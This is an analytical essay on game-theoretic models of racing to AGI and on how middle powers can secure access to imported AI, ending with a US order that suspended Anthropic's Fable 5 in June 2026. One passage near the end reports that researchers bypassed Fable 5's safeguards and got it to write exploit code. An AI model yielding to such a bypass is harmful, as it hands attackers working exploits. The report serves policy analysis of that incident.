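If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The higher chance is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, but accelerating costs c. In general, accelerating is worthwhile when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

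At c = 1, a country gets 7.2 instead of 7 by accelerating if its rival holds back, and 6 instead of 4.8 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 6 each, although each would have got 7 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if neither does.

At c = 2, breaking mutual restraint would reduce a country's payoff from 7 to 6.2, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 5 by accelerating and only 3.8 by holding back. The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. At c = 2, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will accelerate is below 40%. At c = 6, the threshold is 80%.

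In this model, holding back alone always lowers a country's payoff by 1.2, however large c is, because c is the same in both rows of the right-hand column. The cautious country's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. Both countries lose c even if the cautious one wins the race with a carefully built AGI.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues from the same feature that once a rival is already racing, a catastrophe that would hit both countries equally cancels out of each country's decision, so even a much greater danger wouldn't deter them. This holds only if a country faces the same danger whether or not it races. If the danger instead comes only from the AGI that wins, the lone cautious country in RAND's example would get 5.8 − 0.7c, which is better than the 7 − c it would get by racing once c exceeds 4. Mutual restraint would be stable once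 c exceeds about 1.7.

Tan also suggests sharing the prize. If the winner in RAND's example had to give the loser 2 of its 10, coming first would be worth 8 and coming second 6. The gain from accelerating would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, and mutual restraint would be stable even at c = 1. Each country would have to trust the other to share the prize after winning, which would be difficult if the prize were world domination.

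### When the race lasts for years

RAND also models a race with many rounds. Each round has a probability p of ending without AGI, in which case both countries earn income from ordinary AI. If p is 90%, an average of nine rounds pass without AGI. Suppose a country earns 1 in each of these rounds, or 1.1 if it alone accelerates. The extra income adds up to an average of 0.9, so c must exceed 2.1 rather than 1.2 to make mutual restraint stable. If careful development earned more, perhaps because customers trusted it, this income would lower the threshold for c instead.

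Repeated rounds also let countries punish cheating. They could agree to hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. With the same numbers and c = 1, if each country still earns 1 per round when both race, keeping the agreement is worth 16 to each (7 from AGI and 9 from income along the way). Cheating is worth about 15.2, because the cheat gets only one round's head start before a race that leaves both worse off. Restraint can therefore be stable even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

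The threat of punishment works only if each country can check what the other is doing, because a country that could cheat indefinitely without being seen would get 17.1. Cooperation also collapses if both countries know which round will be the last. Neither would have a reason to hold back in that round, so the threat to stop cooperating then would not deter cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

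### When the careful country can still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest for superintelligence in which the danger depends on who wins. A state that races has a safety level of s = 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that "pauses" develops superintelligence with full precautions rather than stopping. It is slower but can still win, and its safety level of s = 1 means that its victory carries no such risk.

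If both states make the same choice, the one ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ sets how much luck matters. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 1 − s to its lead. If the two are otherwise equal and σ = 0.1, the state that races wins about 82% of the time.

A safe win is worth 1, losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. When W = 1, the loser gets nothing, and pausing makes sense only if C is greater than the chance of a safe win that the state gives up divided by the amount that pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe. The last column of the table gives this threshold, calculated from unrounded figures.

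| Whose choice, and what the rival does | Chance of a safe win if it races / pauses | Chance of catastrophe if it races / pauses | Pausing pays if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal state, rival pauses | 69.5% / 50% | 12.3% / 0% | 1.59 |
| Equal state, rival races | 42.5% / 18.2% | 15% / 12.3% | 8.86 |
| Leader (Δ = 0.2), laggard pauses | 82.5% / 88.1% | 14.6% / 0% | Always pays |
| Leader (Δ = 0.2), laggard races | 74.9% / 62.2% | 15% / 5.7% | 1.35 |
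| Laggard, leader pauses | 32.1% / 11.9% | 5.7% / 0% | 3.56 |
| Laggard, leader races | 10.1% / 2.9% | 15% / 14.6% | 16.4 |

Between equal states, a mutual pause is stable once C, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good winning is, reaches about 1.6. Pausing alone is much harder for either of them to justify. It lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by less than 3, so C has to be above 8.9. A leader that pauses alone will probably still win, so it gives up only about 13 points while making a catastrophe 9 points less likely, and C only has to be above 1.35. A laggard that pauses alone hardly affects the danger, since the leader's AI is the one likely to cause a catastrophe.

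The paper sorts the outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in RAND's game at c = 2. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. Equal rivals are in Preemption below 1.59, in Trust from there to 8.86, and in Safe Harmony above that. With a lead of 0.2, Trust disappears. Both states race below 1.35, only the laggard races between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause above 3.56. The lead removes mutual suspicion because the leader no longer needs the laggard's promise, but it creates a range in which the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution.

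These thresholds are sensitive to the inputs. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning (W = 0.7), the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures luck in the race, because one of the two states always wins in the formula, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. They base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. The same number sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so their model cannot represent a precaution that takes a week and removes most of the danger.

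The paper presents its results as a case for a moratorium, but they better support developing superintelligence slowly and carefully. If a state stopped completely and for good, its racing rival would always win and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 15%. Stopping alone would then never benefit the state, as in RAND's model. Restraint is worthwhile for a leading state because its own, safer system might arrive first.

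### A trap or a lack of trust?

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, so neither has any reason to abandon a partner who stays. But a hunter who doubts his partner will go after a rabbit. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this structure a trust dilemma and argues that it fits the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

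*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has the simplest version. The winner of the race gains W and the loser loses W, but if the winner loses control of its AI, both lose D instead. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If q is the probability of doom, a state that builds while its rival holds back gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when q is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

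With a 15% chance of doom, this formula requires doom to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Most of the gap arises because the post counts losing as −W, while the paper counts it as zero. On the paper's scale, 5.7 becomes 2.3. The rest of the gap arises because a state that builds alone is certain to win in the post but wins only 82% of the time in the paper.

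The post replied to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He wrote that nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, but nobody could retaliate against a rival's working superintelligence. His argument overstates the case against mutual restraint, because 50% is the threshold only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than losing the race. It is more convincing if the rival is secretly building, since in the post's own model, a state that holds back while its rival builds does worse at any chance of doom below 100%.

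Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state's choice depends on how likely its rival is to build. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If something cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, it would hold back, even though its view of the technology hadn't changed. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI strong enough to defeat a nuclear power would endanger the winning country even if the AI stayed under control, because the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy.

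Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, is more pessimistic. Its model of the United States and China includes sabotage. Economic growth is highest if the two cooperate, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. New "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, repetition helps because a country that cheats risks losing future cooperation. It can't help that way if the two countries never start cooperating.

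Sabotage may be harder than a payoff table suggests. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND project on AGI, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hacking and bribery are cheaper, though, and a country could deny using them.

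### How long could a leader wait?

A leader could stop for six months, watch its rival, and start again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leader could pause before being overtaken. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. Say the follower is 6 units behind and at first advances 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, the follower needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, rather than the 6 it would need at a constant pace. A leader that kept advancing by at least 0.2 units a month would never lose its lead as long as those rates held.

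Gan's full model produces a similar result. In it, a leader with a six-month advantage, about the size of the American lead in models, can pause for about 12 months. If it continues its safety research meanwhile, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length reduces it to 27%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the leader's own pause.

The 80% comes from an illustrative scenario, not data. The model also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes development, perhaps because that country can then protect the others. With a mutual pause of two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under this assumption, but 79% if the second country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too. The time available for a pause also depends on the rival's compute. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader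 would catch up in 4.4 months. China has far less compute than the United States, so the United States could probably pause for longer before being caught than China could if their positions were reversed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any moment, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of it. Each company can race or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does. If the risk is low, pacing can't last. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, permanent racing isn't stable, because the leader gains by pacing for a short time even if its rival never slows down.

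In one example, safety advances at half the companies' top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Pacing becomes possible when the risk of disaster, measured as an average rate, reaches 0.5, and permanent racing stops being stable when that risk exceeds 1. At a risk of 0.9, a leader that paces alone until its rival catches up, and then races, gets a payoff of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of 1.5%.

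This contradicts Tan's claim that greater danger never deters a race already under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced AI in existence, so only the leader can reduce it for everyone by slowing down. In the pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up. Pacing is harder to sustain at intermediate risk if the companies can hide new models for a while before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

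### Where the models are weakest

Most of these models have two players. Adding players makes collective restraint less likely, because it fails if any one of them refuses to hold back. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, all five would do so only 59% of the time. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", where the least cautious developer decides the outcome. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each company races harder as more companies join. With three companies, the most dangerous stretch of development takes 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals also slow down, but by less than they would under a common rule.

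The models also tend to assume that both sides see the danger in the same way. Suppose that in RAND's example one country believes c is 2 and the other believes it is 1. The second will accelerate whatever the first does. The first would have held back with a like-minded rival, but its best reply is now to accelerate too. One complacent government is therefore enough to start a race between equals. A clear leader is less vulnerable in Roussel and colleagues' model, because it might pause no matter how little the laggard worried. Doubts about the other side's judgement can also keep a race going. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can stop for good, and each sees at once if the other does. They still race until disaster strikes if neither has much confidence that the other is rational.

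States aren't single decision-makers either. RAND assumes that governments control the pace of development, but in the United States private companies pay for nearly all of it. Their shareholders get the extra income from accelerating, while everyone bears the danger. Roussel and colleagues add that a president who faces an election within four years may care more about quick results than about the country's long-term interest. A country could therefore race even when the payoff table shows that it should hold back.

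Several of the models also assume that the contest ends when one side wins. If the loser could soon copy the winner's AI, B would be close to A. In RAND's example, raising B from 4 to 9 reduces the benefit of accelerating from 1.2 to 0.2, so even a small danger would make mutual restraint stable. But if the loser builds its own system afterwards, the world faces the risk twice, so a careful winner may not have prevented anything.

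Finally, all these models assume that going faster is more dangerous. In the Perry World House collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable. If she is right and acceleration adds no danger, c is zero in RAND's model. Both countries would then accelerate and get 7, the same as if both had held back, so there would be no dilemma.

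I find the case for a temporary pause by the leading state more convincing than any of the exact thresholds. Nobody has measured C or c, and a government that wanted to race could choose values that favored racing. But the pattern across the models makes sense: a state can gain by holding back alone if its own AI is the main source of danger and it is far enough ahead to wait. A state that is level with its rival or behind gives up much more of its chance of winning by holding back, and makes the world only slightly safer.

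### Why middle powers are different

A middle power has almost no chance of building AGI first, whatever it does. If a huge national programme raised that chance from zero to 0.1%, the gain with RAND's numbers would be 0.001 × 6 = 0.006. If the country instead used other countries' AI better and raised B from 4 to 5, it would gain 1, over 150 times as much. The models treat B as fixed because they are about rivals who might win, but B is most of what a middle power's policy can change. It depends on prices, skills and whether foreign suppliers keep serving the country.

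A middle power that declines to build its own frontier model is therefore not in the position of the lone cautious country in RAND's table. That country loses 1.2 because holding back lowers its chance of coming first by 20 points, and the middle power never had such a chance to lose. The middle power's restraint also doesn't make the race much safer, at least while only the most advanced systems are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. As the cost of matching today's frontier falls, more countries will be able to build systems that are dangerous in themselves, and their caution will matter more.

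RAND's second-place payoff, B, depends on the loser adopting the winner's AGI. A country that hardly uses AI and lacks the skills or electricity to adopt AGI would get much less than B and still bear its share of any catastrophe.

A choice that others make affects both kinds of country a great deal. If c is 2 for every country, a middle power gains 2 when both leading powers hold back instead of racing, twice as much as it gained by raising B from 4 to 5.

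## How far can a country get with AI that others build?

A middle power has little influence over who builds the best AI, but a lot over how well its own people use it. In a series of essays on middle powers, the policy researcher Leicht advises them not to enter a race they can't win. Nearly all of them are far behind in energy, compute and talent, and they have less venture capital to catch up with. He recommends that they buy only enough compute to run essential AI at home. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

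Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes a similar case for Britain and Canada. It argues that in manufacturing, health care and shipping, a model "near the front of the pack" is good enough if people integrate it properly into their work, though some military systems may need to be milliseconds faster than an enemy's. The argument's strength depends on how near the front a country can stay without building its own models, and at what price.

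### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A country that rents the best American models over the internet isn't behind as long as the seller keeps serving it. It can keep open-weight models regardless, but they are weaker. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

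The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Several earlier flagships were between two and six months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, about the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected such tuning in Kimi's previous version, which he guessed was six months behind.

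An average also hides large differences between tasks. These five results for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from a longer table in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (higher is better).

| Task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about office documents | 64.4 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| General work at a computer's command line | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
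| Scientific work at the command line | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| Very hard exam questions | 39.4 | 65.8 | 60.9 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 74.7 | 100 | 91.0 |

A tax office could use Kimi and lose very little, while a physics laboratory or a cyber-defence agency would notice the difference. But small differences in tables like this mean nothing. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes Alibaba's charts, in which Kimi beats Opus 5.5 on the general command-line test by 67.2 to 59.6.

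The gap may also soon widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. American officials have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. If much of the progress in open models came from rented chips and American models' answers, past gaps are a poor guide to future ones.

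### What a free model costs to run

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed with some loss of precision. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least five chips to hold the compressed model and twenty to hold the full one. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, an eight-chip machine, which is enough for the compressed model, would cost about $350,000 a year, which a ministry or a university could afford but a village school couldn't.

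Most users would pay by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. When Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came out, it cost overseas customers $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). If each of a country's 500,000 civil servants had the model read a million tokens and write 200,000 every working day, the bill would be $3.20 per person per day, or around $350 million a year. A country with its own model would still have to pay to run it, as well as to train it.

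Much smaller models run on ordinary equipment. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and can be compressed to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop graphics card. It scores 20 on an index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the best closed model scores 65. It may still be the most useful of the three for a clinic with an unreliable internet connection, because it can run on a computer there.

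Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes how the cost of a task drops enormously once an open model can do it. Meanwhile, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A country that relies on open models can therefore expect to pay very little for established uses of AI but to get each new use late.

### Will Chinese companies keep releasing their models?

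Chinese companies still give away strong models, but no longer routinely. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. In August 2026 Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. In November it withheld the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max, and promised only that smaller versions would follow. Moonshot published its own flagship that month.

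The Chinese government may also limit foreign access to Chinese models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), it proposed in October 2026 to require an export licence for the weights of any model that passes one of three thresholds: 10^26 operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No Chinese model had reached the training threshold by then, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is well over the parameter threshold.

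The proposal looks more like a way to supervise open releases than a way to end them. It exempts technology that is already public, and officials have promised simpler licensing for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered so they can keep releasing models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models.

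If it did, users elsewhere would keep the models they had already downloaded and could switch to Ergo for newer ones. By Raschka's measure, that would set them back about three months at first. If American companies stopped as well, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be at least 15 months behind by December 2027. Many offices could tolerate that lag for a while, but a country that had planned its whole AI policy around free models would have to start paying for closed ones.

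### Do the countries that build AI also use it most?

Countries that build frontier AI models don't necessarily have the largest share of people using generative AI. Stanford HAI puts that share at 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. Singapore is at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%, though neither has a developer of frontier models. Use rises with income per person, so a rich country can adopt AI widely without building it, and a poor one will probably struggle to adopt it even if it builds its own. A student who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same in these figures as an engineer who works with AI all day, so the figures can't show which economy gains the most.

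Singapore has deliberately taken this approach. It has a small population, and its hot climate makes data centres expensive to cool. Its 2023 AI strategy committed $743 million and aimed to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 within five years, according to Atlas Institute (2025). The strategy supports more than 200 uses of AI in health care, transport and urban planning. The government tests AI in its own offices first, which gives suppliers a customer and lets other organisations learn from its mistakes.

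An adopter can also avoid relying on one supplier. Chatham House calls this hedging and gives Japan as an example. Japan uses American chips and cloud services, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank on networks, and pays for Japanese-language models for its own government. To stay free to switch, a government has to write contracts that require different companies' systems to work together, and employ people skilled enough to connect them. This costs more than buying everything from one company. Chatham House also warns that a country can get locked in gradually, as data formats and staff training build up around one supplier.

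### Trading something for access

The United Arab Emirates chose to tie itself to the United States. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data centre venture, and offered money and energy in return for large data centres and access to advanced models. Chatham House describes it as a valued partner rather than a vassal.

The Emirati government's success was partly diplomatic. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers, with different limits on how many advanced chips they could import. Leicht recounts in *The Awareness Gap* that the Trump administration scrapped these rules, largely because they would have blocked a deal with the Emirates. He complains that most other middle powers had barely reacted when Washington assigned them a tier.

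In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht thinks other countries could make similar bargains. American developers are short of sites and electricity, and voters there are losing patience with new data centres, so he suggests that a middle power could host American data centres in exchange for exclusive access to the AI that runs in them. He argues that Washington would find such a deal hard to break, because it would lose compute it had already paid for. Chatham House is less confident, and calls aligning with one superpower a bet that it will stay both willing and able to provide access. Few countries have as much spare capital and energy to offer as the Emirates.

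A country can also bargain with something AI developers can't do without. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. South Korea leads in making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Both countries could offer these products in return for access to the best models.

Leicht argues more broadly that as AI makes intelligence abundant, everything else becomes scarcer by comparison. An AI can design a drug or a drone, but somebody has to manufacture it. He expects the United States to want allies with factories, because AI multiplies whatever industrial capacity a country already has. In an invented example, American industry has a capacity of 100, its allies 80 and China 150, and AI multiplies American and allied output by 2 and Chinese output by 1.8. The United States alone would produce 200 against China's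 270, but with its allies it would produce 360. An American government that was ahead in AI might therefore still trade access to it for German or Japanese production.

But nobody knows which inputs will be scarce in ten years. ASML's position took decades to build, and Chatham House calls it an open question which companies will hold similar positions in the 2030s. It recommends that a government pick one or two niches and give itself the power to block foreign takeovers of the companies in them. Leicht concedes that no such position lasts forever, but he still likes the strategy because a country with better factories would benefit even if AI disappointed.

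### Pooling, and what it costs

Middle powers could also build parts of their AI together. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others share whatever requires great scale, such as major training runs, computing sites and testing. Each country would keep control of the applications it builds on this shared base.

Brookings admits that nearly free Chinese models weaken the commercial case for another general-purpose model. It therefore proposes concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a government may refuse a Chinese system however cheap it is. The members would commit to buying from one another so that developers had customers from the start. Competing companies could train a shared model without handing over their data, because each factory would do its part of the training on site and send out only the results. Japan's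 Noetra project, which has 44 investors, would be one starting point.

The European Union's programme for AI gigafactories gives an idea of the price. In February 2025 the EU announced a goal of €20 billion. In the tender it opened in July 2026, it offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU itself, and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. If all of that arrives, the total will be about $35 billion, less than the five largest American builders of data centres together spend in three weeks.

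Brookings thinks a serious joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. The Center for European Policy Analysis estimates that European sovereignty in cloud computing and AI would cost close to $600 billion over ten years, or about $60 billion a year. The EU could afford that, at roughly 0.3% of its output. But Amazon alone plans to spend more than three times that annual amount in 2026, so the money would buy Europe independence in some layers of the AI stack but not a place at the frontier.

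Adopting AI would cost much less. Singapore's $743 million comes to about $140 per resident. An equally generous programme for the EU's 450 million people would cost around $62 billion, roughly one year's spending in the ten-year sovereignty estimate. It would not protect Europe from a supplier withdrawing its service, however, and the other nine years of spending is meant to provide that protection.

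Politics is an obstacle as well as money. EU members compete over which of them will host the data centres and whose company will lead, and they must all agree to any change to the EU's budget or revenue. Chatham House thinks smaller groups with a shared advantage, such as the Nordic countries or the Gulf states, may find it easier to cooperate.

### The permanent periphery

Leicht worries that countries that don't build frontier AI could get the risks without the benefits. Foreign competitors that use AI can disrupt a country's economy by taking its customers, even if the country doesn't use AI itself. The new revenue goes to companies abroad, which its government can't easily tax, so it would have less money for welfare just when more people needed it. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) describes this as two shifts at once, from wages to profits and from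 the countries that use AI to the countries that build it.

How bad this would be depends on what happens to the savings. Suppose an accounting firm breaks even and pays 100 employees €50,000 each. The government collects 40% of those wages, or €2 million a year. AI then takes over half the work, so the firm lays off half its staff and saves €2.5 million in wages. It pays part of that to a foreign supplier, and the government taxes the rest as profit at 25%.

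| What happens | Change in yearly tax revenue |
|---|---|
| The supplier charges €0.5 million and the workers find equally well-paid jobs | +€0.5 million |
| The supplier charges €0.5 million and the workers stay unemployed | −€0.5 million |
| The supplier charges €2.3 million and the workers stay unemployed | −€0.95 million |
| The firm refuses AI and a foreign rival that uses it takes all the work, leaving everyone unemployed | −€2 million |

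The example leaves out unemployment benefits and anything customers save through lower prices. The result seems to depend most on whether people find new work and whether AI suppliers have to compete on price. Open-weight models add price competition even in a country that never uses them, because they limit what closed suppliers can charge for work that both can do. The last row shows the worst result, which is the main risk for a country that adopts little or no AI.

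Leicht expects such countries to end up on a "permanent periphery", where they would keep getting richer at an ordinary pace while the centre grew faster. If the periphery grew by 2% a year and the centre by 5%, the periphery's economy would grow by almost half in 20 years but shrink by 44% relative to the centre's. Voters might not notice much wrong until their country had lost most of its influence.

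This is not an argument for building a national frontier model. Leicht thinks countries are most likely to end up on the periphery by trying and failing to become self-sufficient. A government that wants a national champion makes its ministries buy domestic AI, then adds barriers against foreign products. Companies that have to use worse AI become less competitive, so the government has to protect them too. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered their industries and later returned to the world market, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. Middle powers with ageing populations would fall further behind while sheltered, because the AI frontier is advancing faster than they are.

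He recommends importing the best AI and preparing for the disruption by adopting Denmark's system, in which employers can dismiss workers easily but the state pays generous temporary benefits and retrains them. In an interview with Tom Reed, he favoured paying for this through corporate income tax rather than a tax on AI use. Corporate income tax would work in the first two rows of the table, where most of the savings stay with a domestic firm, but would raise very little in the third.

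Chatham House argues that middle powers have options between winning and losing. A country can specialise, align, share or hedge, and although none of these brings full sovereignty, each gives it some say in how it develops and uses AI. This fairly answers the view that only the two leaders will have choices. It doesn't answer Leicht's point about growth, since a country could choose its dependencies carefully and still fall further behind every year.

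The advocates of deployment answer it by arguing that a slightly weaker model puts a country at very little disadvantage. Leicht responds that in some activities there is no such thing as good enough, because one side's AI competes directly against the other's. His examples are hacking, financial trading and services that companies sell on a large scale. A hospital in Toronto can use a six-month-old model because it isn't trying to outwit a hospital in Boston, but a Toronto bank can't safely do the same if the hackers attacking it have the newest model.

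Both sides seem right about different parts of the economy. The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro fit that division, since it matches the best American models on office documents but is far behind them at exploiting software flaws. A middle power could run most of its public services on open models and pay for the best closed ones where it faces an opponent. Leicht's forecast depends most on what share of the country's economy faces an opponent, and nobody has a good estimate of that share.

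How far a country can get with imported AI could also depend on whether the two leading powers come to treat AI mainly as a product, like oil, or mainly as a weapon. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes both cases. If they treat it like oil, a country needs only enough export income to buy it, and may be able to play the two sellers off against each other. If they treat it like a weapon, they will share their best systems only with allies they trust to guard them, and other countries will have to use older models even if they can pay for better ones.

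## What happens when a supplier's government cuts off access?

In June 2026 the US government restricted two commercial AI models, treating them more like weapons than like oil, and foreign customers lost access within hours. Middle powers that buy their AI abroad are the most exposed to such decisions. Their politicians had long feared that the US government could cut off their access with a "kill switch", but nobody was sure that US law gave it that power.

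*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how dependence becomes leverage. Global networks tend to develop hubs, through which most of the money, goods or information passes. A government with authority over a hub can watch what others send through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut them out (the "chokepoint effect"). For example, when the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened penalties against foreign firms, even those without an American office. The threat was serious because the United States is central to the world's financial network.

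A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with the messaging system that banks use for transfers. The United States and its allies could monitor the banks' system and exclude a country from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic through American companies, but had no institution for making them cut off another state. Until June 2026, AI models looked much more like the internet than like the banks' system.

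### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

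Commerce did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that these flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any trick. It argued that recalling every model with a similarly narrow weakness would practically stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the same exploit, and all succeeded. One was Kimi K2.7, from China, so on this evidence the order denied British and Japanese users a capability that Chinese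 users already had.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A White House official gave Politico a different account, calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Some observers suspected that Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon had played a part.

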